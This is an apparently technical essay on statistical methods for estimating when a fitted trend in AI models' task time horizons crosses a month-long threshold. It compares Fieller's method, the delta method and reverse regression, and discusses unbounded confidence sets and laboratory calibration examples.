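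Other studies found similar results. In *Confidence bounds for the extremum determined by a quadratic regression*, Lye and Hirschberg (2004) simulated intervals for the turning point of a curve, which is also a ratio of regression coefficients. They found that Fieller's interval may have "dramatically better coverage" unless the coefficient in the denominator is estimated very precisely. Hirschberg and Lye also reviewed the simulation literature and concluded that Fieller's method consistently beats the delta method.

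Fieller's method also seems to tolerate some departure from normal errors. In simulations by von Luxburg and Franz, its coverage stayed slightly above the stated 90% when one of the two variables was strongly skewed, even with 20 observations. Wang and colleagues found coverage slightly below the stated level in some of their skewed settings. Neither study tried samples as small as five, where one outlying model can shift the whole fitted line.

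### How precise the slope has to be

*A graphic comparison of the Fieller and Delta intervals for ratios* (Hirschberg and Lye, 2017) reports that many papers have found the two intervals to coincide when the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. This is the only explicit rule in this literature that is easy to apply. For the five models, the denominator is well over three standard errors from zero, yet the late ends of the two intervals are 15 months apart.

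Part of the explanation is that the rule doesn't depend on how far the target is from the data. In one example, Hirschberg and Lye estimate the fare at which a Titanic passenger had an even chance of survival. The slope is 5.5 standard errors from zero, about the same as for the five models, and the two intervals nearly coincide. But the estimated fare, about £49, is within the range that passengers paid, where an error in the slope matters little.

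The rule also doesn't account for sample size. A slope three standard errors from zero gives a g of 0.43 with plenty of data but 1.13 with only five points. In the five-point case, Fieller's set has no upper end.

Judging by g makes more sense because g already includes the critical value. (The function described in R Documentation's *fieller {qra}* returns g along with the limits.) The table applies the two formulas for the delta method's error to a crossing two years after the average date. The second and third columns give the slope's t-statistic that produces each g in a 95% interval.

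| g | t-statistic, plenty of data | t-statistic, five points | Early end too early by | Late end too early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.6 | 31.8 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 30 days | 47 days |
| 0.10 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 55 days | 107 days |
| 0.30 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 141 days | 484 days |
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 214 days | 1,246 days |

The 1940 British standard that Irwin quoted was much stricter than the rule of three. Its limit of 7.75 standard errors corresponds to g = 0.064 with plenty of data, and matching that with five points would take a slope 12.6 standard errors from zero. For long extrapolations, a limit on g between 0.05 and 0.1 seems about right. Above that, the late end of the interval is off by months, and the error grows quickly.

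Coverage doesn't follow the slope's precision in a simple way, though. Wang and colleagues also simulated three real experiments on the dose at which half of the subjects respond. The delta method's interval covered the true dose 93.9% of the time where the slope was 8.4 standard errors from zero, 90.8% where it was 3.5, and 98.5% where it was only 3.0. The outcomes in these experiments were yes or no, so the errors were not normal, and the results are an imperfect guide to a straight-line trend. They do show that requiring a minimum precision for the slope is a rough safeguard and doesn't guarantee any particular coverage.

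### The logarithm of the waiting time

A common repair is to apply the delta method to the logarithm of the waiting time and then convert back. This gives a lopsided interval with its long side late, and no end of it can fall before the starting date. With W as the waiting time, the ends are

W / exp(t·SE/W) and W · exp(t·SE/W)

where SE is the standard error of the crossing date, 125 days for the five models. Counting from the average release date, the standard error is 17% of the wait. Multiplied by 3.18 and exponentiated, that becomes a factor of 1.73. Dividing and multiplying 729 days by 1.73 gives 422 and 1,259 days, or mid-August 2026 to late November 2028.

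This interval is better than the plain delta interval at both ends, but it still ends 11 months before Fieller's. A deeper problem is that the repair doesn't specify the date from which to count the waiting time. The standard error of the crossing date is 125 days whichever starting date is used, but that is a larger fraction of a shorter wait.

| Waiting time counted from | Early end | Late end |
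|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2019 | early June 2026 | mid-August 2028 |
| 19 June 2025 (average release date) | mid-August 2026 | late November 2028 |
| 24 November 2025 (release of the latest model) | early September 2026 | mid-January 2029 |
| 1 October 2026 | late November 2026 | mid-January 2030 |

Every row uses the same five models and the same fitted line, but counts time from a different starting date. Counting from 2019 gives almost the same interval as the plain delta method, and the difference would shrink towards zero as the starting date moved earlier. Counting from October 2026, as someone asking "how long from now?" might do, puts the late end beyond Fieller's and rules out any crossing before that date, regardless of the data. No starting date reproduces both ends of Fieller's interval. Fieller's method doesn't need a starting date because it tests calendar dates directly.

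The average release date is probably the most defensible starting point, because the errors in the height and slope of the line are uncorrelated there. Even so, under the same assumptions as before, the repaired interval would end before the true date in about 3.3% of samples and start after it in about 1.6%. Using the logarithm assumes that the slope is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. But the slope's 95% interval runs from 46% to 154% of the estimate, so the trend could take up to 2.2 times as long as estimated, which is more than the factor of 1.73 allows.

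## Four models: when the interval has no upper end

Claude Opus 4.5, the last of those five models, came out in late November 2025. A forecaster working that August, just after the release of GPT-5, would have had only the other four. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 removes the upper end of the interval.

The line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 has a slope of 3.74 doublings a year, a doubling time of 98 days. The average release date is 10 May 2025 and the average score is 6.81 doublings, or 112 minutes. From there the line takes 633 days to reach 167 hours, which puts the crossing in early February 2027, four months earlier than with five models. (These are hand calculations too, for illustration only.)

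The four releases span less than six months, so Sₓₓ is only 0.107 and the slope's standard error is 1.01 doublings a year, nearly twice what it was with five models. The slope's t-statistic is 3.69. Four points leave two degrees of freedom, for which the critical t-value is 4.30, so g is 1.36. Fieller's formula divides by 1 − g, which is now negative.

| Method | Crossing dates it allows |
|---|---|
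| Delta method, 95% | January 2025 to February 2029 |
| Fieller, 95% | every date after late February 2026, and every date before about November 2014 |
| Fieller, 90% | April 2026 to August 2033 |

These horizons were not available in August 2025, because they come from the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. A line fitted to the same models' horizons on the old suite crosses the threshold in December 2027 with a g of 1.20, so its 95% set has no upper end either.

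### Why the test never rejects a late date

The table applies Fieller's test to six dates, with the critical value of 4.30.

| Candidate date | Height minus threshold (doublings) | Standard error | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2010 | −64.0 | 15.6 | −4.11 | kept |
| 1 January 2020 | −26.5 | 5.4 | −4.89 | rejected |
| 1 January 2026 | −4.1 | 0.67 | −6.04 | rejected |
| 1 July 2026 | −2.2 | 1.17 | −1.90 | kept |
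| 1 January 2030 | +10.9 | 4.7 | 2.32 | kept |
| 1 January 2100 | +273 | 76 | 3.61 | kept |

By 2100 the fitted line is an implausible 273 doublings above the threshold, yet the test still does not reject 2100 as the crossing date. Far from the data, the gap between the line and the threshold grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and so does its standard error. Their ratio therefore levels off at the slope's t-statistic, 3.69, which is below the 4.30 needed to reject a date. With seven models the ratio levels off at 10.8, high enough that the test eventually rejects late dates.

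The confidence band shows the same result. Its upper edge reaches the 167-hour threshold in late February 2026. Its lower edge peaks at about 87 minutes in mid-August 2025 and then falls indefinitely, so a horizontal line at the threshold enters the band and never leaves it.

### A range of slopes that includes zero

The two half-lines are easier to understand as a set of slopes than as a set of dates. The slope's 95% interval runs from −0.62 to 8.10 doublings a year. At 8.10, the trend reaches the threshold in late February 2026. A slope of 0.5 delays the crossing to 2038 and a slope of 0.1 to about 2090. At a slope of zero, the trend never crosses. The late half-line therefore starts in late February 2026 and has no upper end, because the interval includes slopes all the way down to zero.

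A line with a negative slope that is at 112 minutes in 2025 must have been at 167 hours at some earlier date. That date is about November 2014 for a slope of −0.62, and earlier for negative slopes closer to zero. The early half-line therefore belongs to the falling lines. The two half-lines together correspond to one unbroken range of slopes, and the break in the dates occurs where the slope passes through zero.

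A forecaster can drop the early dates without reducing coverage, because the true date cannot be among them. GPT-2 had a two-second horizon in 2019, so AI systems were not doing month-long tasks in 2014. Von Luxburg and Franz call sets with only one unbounded side implausible because they imply a certainty about the sign of the denominator that the data do not support. That objection is fair when a method produces such a set by itself, but here the certainty comes from older models that the fit leaves out.

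Dropping the early dates does not give the interval an upper end. A slope known to be positive can still be arbitrarily close to zero, which would put the threshold date arbitrarily late, and the four models alone are too little data to rule out that progress had nearly stopped.

### An ellipse and a wedge

Von Luxburg and Franz give a geometric construction that shows when each kind of set appears. For a crossing date, the construction uses a chart with the trend's slope on the horizontal axis and the gap between the threshold and the average score on the vertical axis. The four models give one point, at 3.74 doublings a year and 6.48 doublings. The steepness of the line from the origin to this point, 6.48/3.74 = 1.73, is the estimated wait in years from the average release date. Every other possible wait is likewise the steepness of a line through the origin, and a vertical line represents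 never crossing.

Next, draw an ellipse around the point, extending one critical t-value times the standard error in each direction. At 95%, this is 4.36 to the left and right and 0.71 up and down. The Fieller set consists of the waits whose lines touch the ellipse, and these lines fill a wedge between the two tangents from the origin. There are three possibilities:

- If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, the wedge does not contain a vertical line and the set is a bounded interval. This happens when the slope's t-statistic exceeds the critical value, so that g is below 1.
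- If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the wedge includes the vertical line, and the set is two half-lines.
- If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin touches it, and the set is every date. This happens when the slope's squared t-statistic, plus the squared number of standard errors between the average score and the threshold, is less than the squared critical value.

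The construction also gives a short proof that the coverage is exact. The true slope and the true gap form a point on the line through the origin that corresponds to the true wait. If we measure position only at right angles to this line, the true point is at zero, and the projection of the ellipse is an ordinary 95% t-interval for the true point's position. This interval contains zero in 95% of samples. It contains zero exactly when the line meets the ellipse, which is when the Fieller set contains the true date. The argument holds wherever the ellipse lies, so unbounded sets need no separate treatment.

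The ellipse grows with the confidence level, and for the four models it reaches the vertical axis at 93.4%. As the level approaches that value, the late end of the set moves out quickly, from August 2033 at 90% to about 2080 at 93%. The ellipse reaches the origin only at about 99.9%, because the average score is 39 standard errors below the threshold. A set that contains every date, the most common objection to Fieller's method, therefore hardly ever appears in a long extrapolation. It is a risk when the threshold is close to the average score and the slope is also poorly determined.

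### What the software prints

The R package investr, by Greenwell and Schubert Kabban, computes Fieller limits by default. When the confidence set is two half-lines, its calibration function stops with an error message that describes the line as "not well determined" and lists the half-lines. In their example, these are everything below −282 and above 393. When the set is the whole line, the function returns an estimate, limits of minus and plus infinity, and a warning. The package's Wald option, which uses the delta method, gives finite limits in both cases.

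For the four models, Fieller's formula returns November 2014 and late February 2026. These are the ends of the range that the test rejects, but a spreadsheet may give no warning that they aren't the ends of a confidence interval. If the estimate lies outside the two dates, as February 2027 does here, the range between them is the rejected one. If the confidence set is every date, the formula takes the square root of a negative number and the spreadsheet shows an error.

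### No method can guarantee an upper end

Replacing Fieller's method with one that always gives an upper end would lose the coverage guarantee. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that for a family of problems that includes this one, no confidence interval can have both a finite expected length and a guaranteed coverage above zero. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of models and showed that any procedure whose intervals are always bounded has a guaranteed coverage of zero, whatever its nominal level.

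In outline, the proof starts with a flat true trend and a procedure that always gives a finite late end. The late end varies from sample to sample, but because it is always finite, it falls before some date M, perhaps 2100 or 5000, in 99% of samples. If the true trend instead rises so slightly that it crosses the threshold after M, the data look almost exactly the same. The late end then still falls before M in nearly 99% of samples, and in all of those the interval misses the true crossing. The same argument works for any share below 100%, so the coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero.

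A trend with a true slope of 0.1 doublings a year would cross the threshold after 65 years, but with the release dates and scatter of these four models, that slope is a tenth of a standard error from zero. The probability of any result the data could produce, including an interval that ends before 2085, would differ by at most about 4 percentage points between this trend and a flat one. With a slope of 0.01, the crossing would take about 650 years and the difference would be at most 0.4 points.

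Dufour's argument keeps the ratio fixed and lets the numerator and denominator shrink to zero together. For a crossing date, the trend then lies flat along the threshold in the limit, where the data cannot distinguish one crossing date from another. A valid 95% set must then contain any given date with probability at least 95%, so it must be unbounded at least that often. Dufour also shows that however steep the true slope, a valid procedure has some chance, possibly tiny, of giving an unbounded set.

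These results rule out several obvious repairs. Dufour points out that as long as the intervals stay bounded, neither correcting the standard error nor bootstrapping the usual delta-type statistic can help. More data does not remove the problem either. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that in errors-in-variables models, where the x values are also uncertain, bounded sets have zero minimum coverage at any fixed sample size. Wang and colleagues propose a version of Fieller's method that can always give a bounded interval, using a penalty that keeps the denominator away from zero. It may do well at realistic slopes, but the theorem still applies to it.

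One kind of bootstrap can return an unbounded set when the data warrant it. Hwang (1995) proposed it in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, and it closely mimics Fieller's intervals. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that it can be unbounded because it resamples the test statistic T to find the critical value and then solves the same quadratic inequality as Fieller's method.

The "zero coverage" in the theorem is the minimum over all possible slopes, and it occurs where the slope is almost zero. The theorem rules out a coverage guarantee that holds for every slope, but it does not imply poor coverage at all of them. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the delta method's coverage was only a few percentage points too low unless the denominator was very imprecise.

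A forecaster who rules out slow trends can therefore have an upper end. The average score of the four models is 6.48 doublings below the threshold, so assuming at least one doubling a year gives a crossing by about November 2031. But that date comes almost entirely from the assumption. Assuming that the long-run trend continues is better founded, since METR's 196-day doubling time is based on models going back to 2019. From the same average score, it gives a crossing around the start of November 2028. The forecaster is then relying on the older models and on the belief that the pace hasn't changed, and doubt about that belief may be why they dropped the older models in the first place.

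### A 95% set that is certain to be right

If a procedure returns every possible date, the set certainly contains the true date, so calling it "95% confidence" seems silly. Tsao and Hwang (1998), in *Improved confidence estimators for Fieller's confidence sets*, say that critics often use Fieller's set as an argument against frequentist theory, which judges methods by their performance over repeated samples. Scheffe (1970), in *Multiple Testing Versus Multiple Estimation*, called a confidence set improper if it has a positive probability of yielding a trivially true statement.

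The usual reply, that 95% describes the procedure and not any one set, is correct but concedes the point: the percentage can be a poor description of the set in hand. For the four models, it is possible to say how poor. If the true line and scatter were those fitted to the data, about 49% of repeated samples would give an unbounded set. These sets would contain the true date about 99% of the time, while the bounded ones would contain it about 91% of the time. The 95% is the average of the two. (This ignores the error in the average score, which hardly matters here.)

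According to Franz, Tsao and Hwang keep Fieller's set but state the confidence as 100% when the set excludes nothing and as 95% otherwise. Scheffe instead reformulated the problem as estimating the direction of a line, and derived a proper substitute for Fieller's set. Tsao and Hwang's change seems sensible and has no downside, but it makes no difference for the four models. The 95% set for those models excludes the 11 years from late 2014 to early 2026, so the stated confidence would still be 95%.

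A more practical objection is that nobody can plan around "some time after February 2026, or never". Franz accepts that the result is uncomfortable but argues that it follows from the ratio being estimated, and that "there is no way to force a different outcome". The delta interval has two finite ends, but the data support neither. It starts in January 2025, before the first of the four models came out, when the fitted line was below one hour, 22 standard errors short of the threshold. It ends in February 2029, when the line is only 2.0 standard errors above the threshold, well short of what the test needs to rule out a date.

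An unbounded set can also show why the forecast is weak. It means that the slope is not significantly different from zero at the chosen level, and that a longer record or less noisy measurements are needed to improve the forecast.

### Reporting only when the slope is significant

Many analysts avoid the problem by computing the interval only if the slope passes a significance test, as Greenwell and Schubert Kabban recommend. The slope is significant exactly when g is below 1, so analysts who follow this rule publish the bounded sets and withhold the rest.

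However, the withheld sets count towards the 95%. Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, found that withholding them is unjustifiable because the minimum coverage among the bounded sets can be zero. Tsao used the result to confirm a conjecture about Fieller's sets by Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals.

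The table shows how this works when there is enough data for the critical value to be 1.96. It again leaves out the error in the average score.

| True slope (standard errors above zero) | Share of samples with a bounded set | Coverage among bounded sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 85% | 97% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% |
| 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 13% |

Selecting only the bounded sets does not lower the coverage when the true slope is at least two standard errors above zero. Below that, coverage falls sharply. When the true slope is almost zero, a sample gives a significant slope only if its error is larger than the test allows for, and that same error makes the interval miss. With only four points, coverage starts to fall at larger true slopes. It is 91% among bounded sets even when the true slope is 3.69 standard errors above zero, a value that would look safe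 in the table. This happens because a sample with an accidentally small scatter produces both a significant slope and an interval that is too short.

Selecting for significance also biases the estimated dates. A rising slope is significant only if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true slope is one standard error above zero, every such estimate is at least 1.96 times the true slope, so the estimated wait is at most about half the true one. Published forecasts that had all passed this test would tend to be too early.

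The significance test is still a good warning, as long as the forecaster also publishes any failure. The mistake is to search for a version of the analysis that passes, for instance by moving the start of the trend back one model at a time until the interval becomes finite. Switching from a 95% level to 90% after seeing an unbounded result is a milder form of the same mistake. The interval of April 2026 to August 2033 is a legitimate 90% interval only if the forecaster chose 90% in advance and would have published an unbounded set at that level as well.

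### What a forecaster can still report

When the interval has no upper end, the most useful thing it still gives is an earliest date. The 95% Fieller set begins in late February 2026, but a forecaster who cares only about the earliest date can use a one-sided test, which rejects a date only when the fitted line is too far below the threshold. The critical value then drops from 4.30 to 2.92, and the earliest date moves to late April 2026. The statement "the trend will not reach a month before late April 2026" comes from a procedure that is right in 95% of samples, provided that the trend is rising and the errors are normal and independent. With two degrees of freedom, the assumptions about the errors are almost impossible to check, so the date deserves less trust than the percentage suggests. The date also depends on the task suite, and would have been later on the old one.

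The doubling time can also have a lower limit but no upper one. The steepest slope in the two-sided 95% interval gives a doubling time of 45 days, but the interval also includes a slope of zero, so the doubling time could be arbitrarily long. METR's January post gives a 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 but only a single figure for the doubling time since 2024, which leaves the uncertainty in the later figure out of view.

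The other option is to report the trend's horizon on a fixed date, with its confidence interval read vertically from the band. This involves no division, so the interval is always finite and the impossibility results don't apply.

| Date | Fitted horizon | 95% interval for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 5.2 hours | 1.4 to 19 hours |
| 1 January 2026 | 9.9 hours | 1.3 to 74 hours |
| 1 July 2026 | 36 hours | 1.1 to 1,170 hours |

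The intervals are wide and widen quickly. By July 2026, eleven months after the last of the four models, the interval runs from about an hour to seven months of work (at 167 hours a month). The lower limit falls as the date gets later, for the same reason that the crossing date has no upper end. The intervals show that the four models are useful for forecasting perhaps three to five months ahead, which a single crossing date in February 2027 hides.

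Waiting for another model would also have helped. The four-model line gives a horizon of about 7.6 hours for the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and the model's measured horizon was 5.3 hours. That is half a doubling below the line, well within the expected scatter. Adding the model to the fit roughly tripled Sₓₓ and lowered the critical value, which brought g well below 1 and gave the five-model interval an upper end.

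## Reading a concentration off a calibration line: the problem in its original form

Much of the theory of crossing dates comes from laboratory calibration, which also involves solving a fitted line for x. A technician takes readings from samples of known content and fits a line to those readings. For a sample of unknown content, the technician sets the line equal to its reading and solves for the content.

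Greenwell and Schubert Kabban work through a case with 32 water samples. Each sample has a true amount of arsenic (x) and an amount reported by a field test (y), which contains some error. A new sample gives a reading of 3.0 micrograms per millilitre. The estimate of its true arsenic content from the fitted line is 2.93, so the field test reads slightly high at that level. The 90% Fieller interval is 2.60 to 3.26, and the delta method gives the same limits to within 0.0005.

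### One noisy reading or a fixed level

A chemist might ask how much arsenic was in a sample that gave a reading of 3.0, or what amount of arsenic would make the test read 3.0 on average. The estimate is 2.93 for both questions, but the answer about the sample is less certain because a single reading has its own error.

If the chemist tests the new sample m times and averages the readings, the delta method's standard error is

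(s/b) · √( 1/m + 1/n + (x̂₀ − x̄)² / Sₓₓ )

The extra term, 1/m, accounts for the noise in the new readings. Fieller's formula also adds 1/m to 1/n. For a fixed average level there is no new reading, so the term disappears. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban call the fixed-level problem "regulation" and reserve "calibration" for the problem with a new reading.

With one reading and 32 calibration samples, the first two terms under the root are 1 and 0.03. For a sample near the middle of the range, the third term is small too, so about 97% of the variance comes from the new reading. Adding calibration samples would hardly narrow the chemist's interval, but testing the new sample three times instead of once would make it roughly 40% narrower.

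The relative sizes of the three terms change when a trend is extended far beyond its data. For the seven models from 2023 to 2025, the terms are 1, 0.14 and 1.42. Uncertainty about the slope is the largest part of the variance, and the noise of a new observation would account for about 39%.

### What the wider interval means for a trend

A forecaster chose the threshold of 167 hours rather than measuring it on a model, so finding the crossing date is a fixed-level problem. The right interval for the seven models omits the extra term and runs from March 2027 to October 2028, which is 561 days. Including the term gives the prediction-band interval of January 2027 to December 2028, which is 711 days.

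The wider interval is for dating a single model with a measured horizon of 167 hours and an unknown release date. That model may have come out before the trend reached 167 hours, if it lies above the trend, or after, if it lies below. The 95% refers to repeated samples in which both the seven fitted models and the undated one are drawn anew.

Most people who ask about a threshold want to know when the first model will pass it, and neither interval estimates that date. The first of the many candidates to pass does so partly because it lies above the line. How long before the line it passes depends on how many models developers release.

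For the seven models, one residual standard error corresponds to 83 days of trend. As a rough calculation, suppose the line were known exactly and new models scattered around it independently by that amount. The first model to pass 167 hours would then typically do so about a month before the trend did if there were one release a month, and about three months before if there were one a week. A real forecast of the first passing would need a release schedule, and it would have to separate true differences between models from measurement error, which can also put a model over the threshold.

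### Fitting the line the other way round

Another way to get x from y is reverse regression, which fits x against y from the start. A forecaster would treat the release date as the outcome and the logarithm of the horizon as the explanatory variable, fit a line by least squares, and read off the date at 167 hours. Least squares then minimises the horizontal gaps between the points and the line instead of the vertical ones. The usual method, which fits y against x and then solves for x, gives the classical estimator.

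The term "inverse" can be confusing in this literature because it refers to two different methods. Most of the older papers use it for reverse regression, while Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, use it for the classical method.

The two estimates are closely related. McClelland (1967), in *Linear Calibration*, notes that the slope of the reverse line is R²/b, where R² is the squared correlation between x and y. So

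reverse estimate = x̄ + R² · (y₀ − ȳ) / b

The reverse estimate uses the classical formula but multiplies the distance from the average x by R². If the points lie exactly on a line, R² is 1 and the two estimates are equal. Otherwise the reverse estimate is closer to the average x than the classical one.

Eisenhart argued for the classical estimator in 1939 on the grounds that "the fitting should be done in terms of deviations which actually represent error" (quoted in Muhammad, 1987, *Linear Statistical Calibration*). In the arsenic case, the true amounts are known and the error is in the field test. The release dates in a capability trend are likewise known to the day, and the scatter is in the horizons. Reverse regression treats that scatter as error in the dates.

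People still use it because it saves them from solving the fitted line for the unknown value. Parker and colleagues describe sensors on a NASA test aircraft that turn the angle of a control surface into an electrical signal. Engineers set the angles precisely in the laboratory and record the signals, so the signal is the natural outcome variable. But in the experience of Parker and colleagues, many practitioners at NASA fit the angle against the signal.

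### Krutchkoff's simulations and the replies

Eisenhart's view was accepted for nearly three decades. In 1967 R. G. Krutchkoff compared the two estimators by simulation, using mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true x. He concluded that reverse regression had the smaller error throughout the calibrated range. In 1969 he extended the comparison to values outside that range and, according to Muhammad, found reverse regression better in some cases and the classical estimator better in others.

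McClelland, whose thesis Krutchkoff supervised, tested the same idea with intervals. He simulated an instrument with ten calibration readings at x = 0 and ten at x = 1, then took one new reading at each of six true values between 0 and 1. From each new reading he computed an approximate classical interval and a second interval of the same length centred on the reverse estimate. He repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true value when that value was 0.4.

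| Slope divided by error | Classical, 95% level | Reverse, same length | Classical, 60% level | Reverse, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 99.3% | 60.4% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 96.8% | 59.7% | 66.1% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 95.9% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| 50 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 59.9% | 59.9% |

The interval around the reverse estimate contained the true value noticeably more often when the instrument was noisy, but the choice of estimate made no difference when the instrument was precise. The gain was smaller at the ends of the range. For the noisiest instrument at the 60% level, it was about 11 percentage points at x = 0, compared with 20 at x = 0.4.

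These are real gains, but every true value lay inside the calibrated range, and the replies to Krutchkoff concentrated on this limitation. As Muhammad recounts, Berkson showed in 1969 that the reverse estimator is inconsistent, meaning that it does not settle on the true value however many calibration readings there are. Berkson also showed that its mean squared error is smaller only over a limited range. Halperin found in 1970 that, in large samples, it comes closer to the truth only in an interval around the average x, which he called trivially small. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) adds that Krutchkoff's conclusion holds only for small samples, and that taking more than one reading of the new sample reduces the advantage.

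A large-sample calculation shows how these results fit together. Let v be the variance of the calibration x values, τ the error of a single reading converted into units of x (σ/β), and d the distance of the true x from the average. The classical estimator has a mean squared error of τ²/m when the new sample has m readings. The reverse estimator shrinks everything by the factor ρ = v/(v + τ²). This reduces the noise to ρ²τ²/m but adds a squared bias of (1 − ρ)²d². The reverse estimator comes out ahead when

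d² < (2v + τ²) / m

With a single new reading, the reverse estimator therefore does better within about 1.4 standard deviations of the average, or slightly further out if the instrument is noisy. This region covers the whole calibration range if half the calibration readings are at each end, as in McClelland's design. If they are spread evenly and the instrument is reasonably precise, the region stops short of the ends, which may be why Muhammad calls Krutchkoff's conclusion "not quite" correct. The region shrinks towards the average as the number of new readings grows.

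A fixed threshold has no noise, so it corresponds to an unlimited number of readings. In large samples, reverse regression would then be better only if the crossing date were the average release date. Even for one undated model, the region where reverse regression is better extends only about 483 days from the average date in the seven-model fit, and the estimated crossing is 1,061 days away.

### Whether mean squared error is a fair test

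Williams objected to judging the estimators by mean squared error. Because the estimated slope can fall near zero, the classical estimator has an infinite mean squared error in theory, so any estimator with a finite one beats it, even a fixed guess that ignores the data. *Approaches to Inverse Linear Regression* (Avenhaus, Hopfinger and Jewell, 1980) reports that Williams proved the stronger result that the only unbiased estimator of x has infinite variance, even when the error variance and the sign of the slope are known. He concluded that the finite variance of Krutchkoff's estimator mattered little, and he recommended confidence limits instead.

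Parker and colleagues think the infinite variance has no practical importance for a good instrument, whose slope may be a hundred standard errors from zero. Their simulations, which also included poor instruments, support this for precise ones. They calibrated on x values between −1 and 1, with a true slope of 1, and computed 95% intervals for new readings at five true values in the same range. When the error was 0.01 or 0.1, the delta and reverse intervals had almost the same width, and both contained the true value about 95% of the time.

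When the error was 0.5 and there were six calibration readings, the delta and reverse regression intervals both still had about the right coverage, but the delta intervals were much wider. At x = 1 their average width was 6.5, against 2.9 for reverse regression. That run used 1,000 simulated calibrations 100 times each. In a second run, which used 100,000 calibrations once each, the average width of the delta intervals was 22.9. A jump like this between runs is typical when the expected length is infinite.

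Parker and colleagues also derived approximate biases. The classical estimate is biased away from the average x and the reverse estimate towards it. Repeating the calibration readings reduces the classical bias but leaves the reverse bias unchanged. They conclude that reverse regression is slightly better on interval width and the classical method is definitely better on bias.

Nobody has settled the dispute in general, and statisticians disagree about whether it is over. Fox wrote in 1991 that the early controversy "has largely been resolved", while Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still called it unresolved. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical* (1996) proved that neither estimator always has the smaller mean squared error, for problems that may have several response variables. Among chemists, Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998), in *Inverse calibration predicts better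 than classical calibration*, favoured reverse regression and found that it helps more as measurements become less precise. Their preference seems right for samples that resemble the calibration samples, but not for a crossing date.

### What reverse regression does to a date

For the three sets of models used so far, the two methods give these crossing dates (again hand calculations for illustration).

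| Models | R² | Classical | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, 2023 to 2025 | 0.96 | late October 2027 | mid-September 2027 |
| Five, 2025 | 0.92 | mid-June 2027 | late April 2027 |
| Four, to August 2025 | 0.87 | early February 2027 | mid-November 2026 |

Reverse regression brings every date forward, and by more when the points are more scattered. For the seven models the shift is 43 days, less than half the crossing date's standard error of 103 days, so the methods differ little in accuracy in a sample this small. More data would reduce the standard error but would not remove the shift, and this is the inconsistency Berkson identified. With ten times as many models on the same dates and with the same scatter, the standard error would fall to about 33 days, while reverse regression would still bring the date forward by about 58 days.

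A weak trend causes a worse problem. In the next table, only the slope changes. The four models' release dates, average score and scatter around the line stay the same.

| Slope (doublings a year) | Classical crossing date | Reverse crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.74 (as estimated) | early February 2027 | mid-November 2026 |
| 2 | early August 2028 | start of July 2027 |
| 1 | early November 2031 | late June 2027 |
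| 0.5 | April 2038 | early October 2026 |
| 0.1 | about 2090 | start of September 2025 |
| 0 | never | 10 May 2025 |

A slower trend delays the reverse-regression date, as it should, until the slope falls to about 1.4 doublings a year. Below that, slower progress makes the date earlier, so the latest possible date is mid-August 2027. If the models showed no progress at all, reverse regression would put the crossing on their average release date, when the average horizon was 112 minutes. The date stays finite because R² shrinks faster than the slope b, so R²/b goes to zero instead of infinity.

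For the four models, the usual regression formula applied to the reverse line also gives a finite interval, with 95% limits of early February 2025 and late August 2028. Fieller's set for the same data has no upper end. The limits from the reverse line can't have 95% coverage for every possible slope, because Dufour's theorem applies to any procedure whose intervals are always bounded. The formula also treats the horizons as fixed and the release dates as random, which is the wrong way round. Muhammad notes that the reverse estimator has no natural theory of intervals.

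### The prior behind the pull

Hoadley gave a Bayesian justification for reverse regression in 1970, using a prior distribution for the unknown x. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that, for a single new reading, one such prior makes the reverse estimate the centre of the updated distribution. That prior is a t-distribution, bell-shaped with heavy tails, with n − 3 degrees of freedom and its centre at the average of the calibration x values. Muhammad describes a matching result by Aitchison and Dunsmore, in which the prior's variance is (1 + 1/n)·Sₓₓ/(n − 5), so its spread comes from the spread of the calibration samples.

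Muhammad gives a simpler version that needs only a prior mean and variance. The best linear estimate of x is a weighted average of the classical estimate and the prior mean, and the classical estimate gets more weight when the prior is vague or the instrument is precise. If the prior mean is x̄ and the prior variance is Sₓₓ/(n − 2), the weight on the classical estimate equals R² and the result is the reverse estimate. An infinite prior variance gives the classical estimate. Muhammad considers an infinite variance unrealistic, and argues that choosing between the estimators requires some view of where future x values will fall.

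In a laboratory, the reverse prior is often sensible. One of Muhammad's examples is the water content of soil, which a slow laboratory method measures accurately and a quick field method measures roughly. If the calibration samples come from the same fields as the later ones, their average and spread are good evidence about the next sample. A very high field reading then probably reflects error as well as high water content, so it makes sense to pull the estimate back towards the average.

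For the seven models, the same prior is centred on 28 November 2024, so it gives a 50% probability that the trend had reached a month-long horizon by then. It gives about 75% that the trend had done so by 24 November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out with a measured horizon of 5.3 hours. It gives less than 5% to a crossing after late October 2027, the classical estimate of the crossing date.

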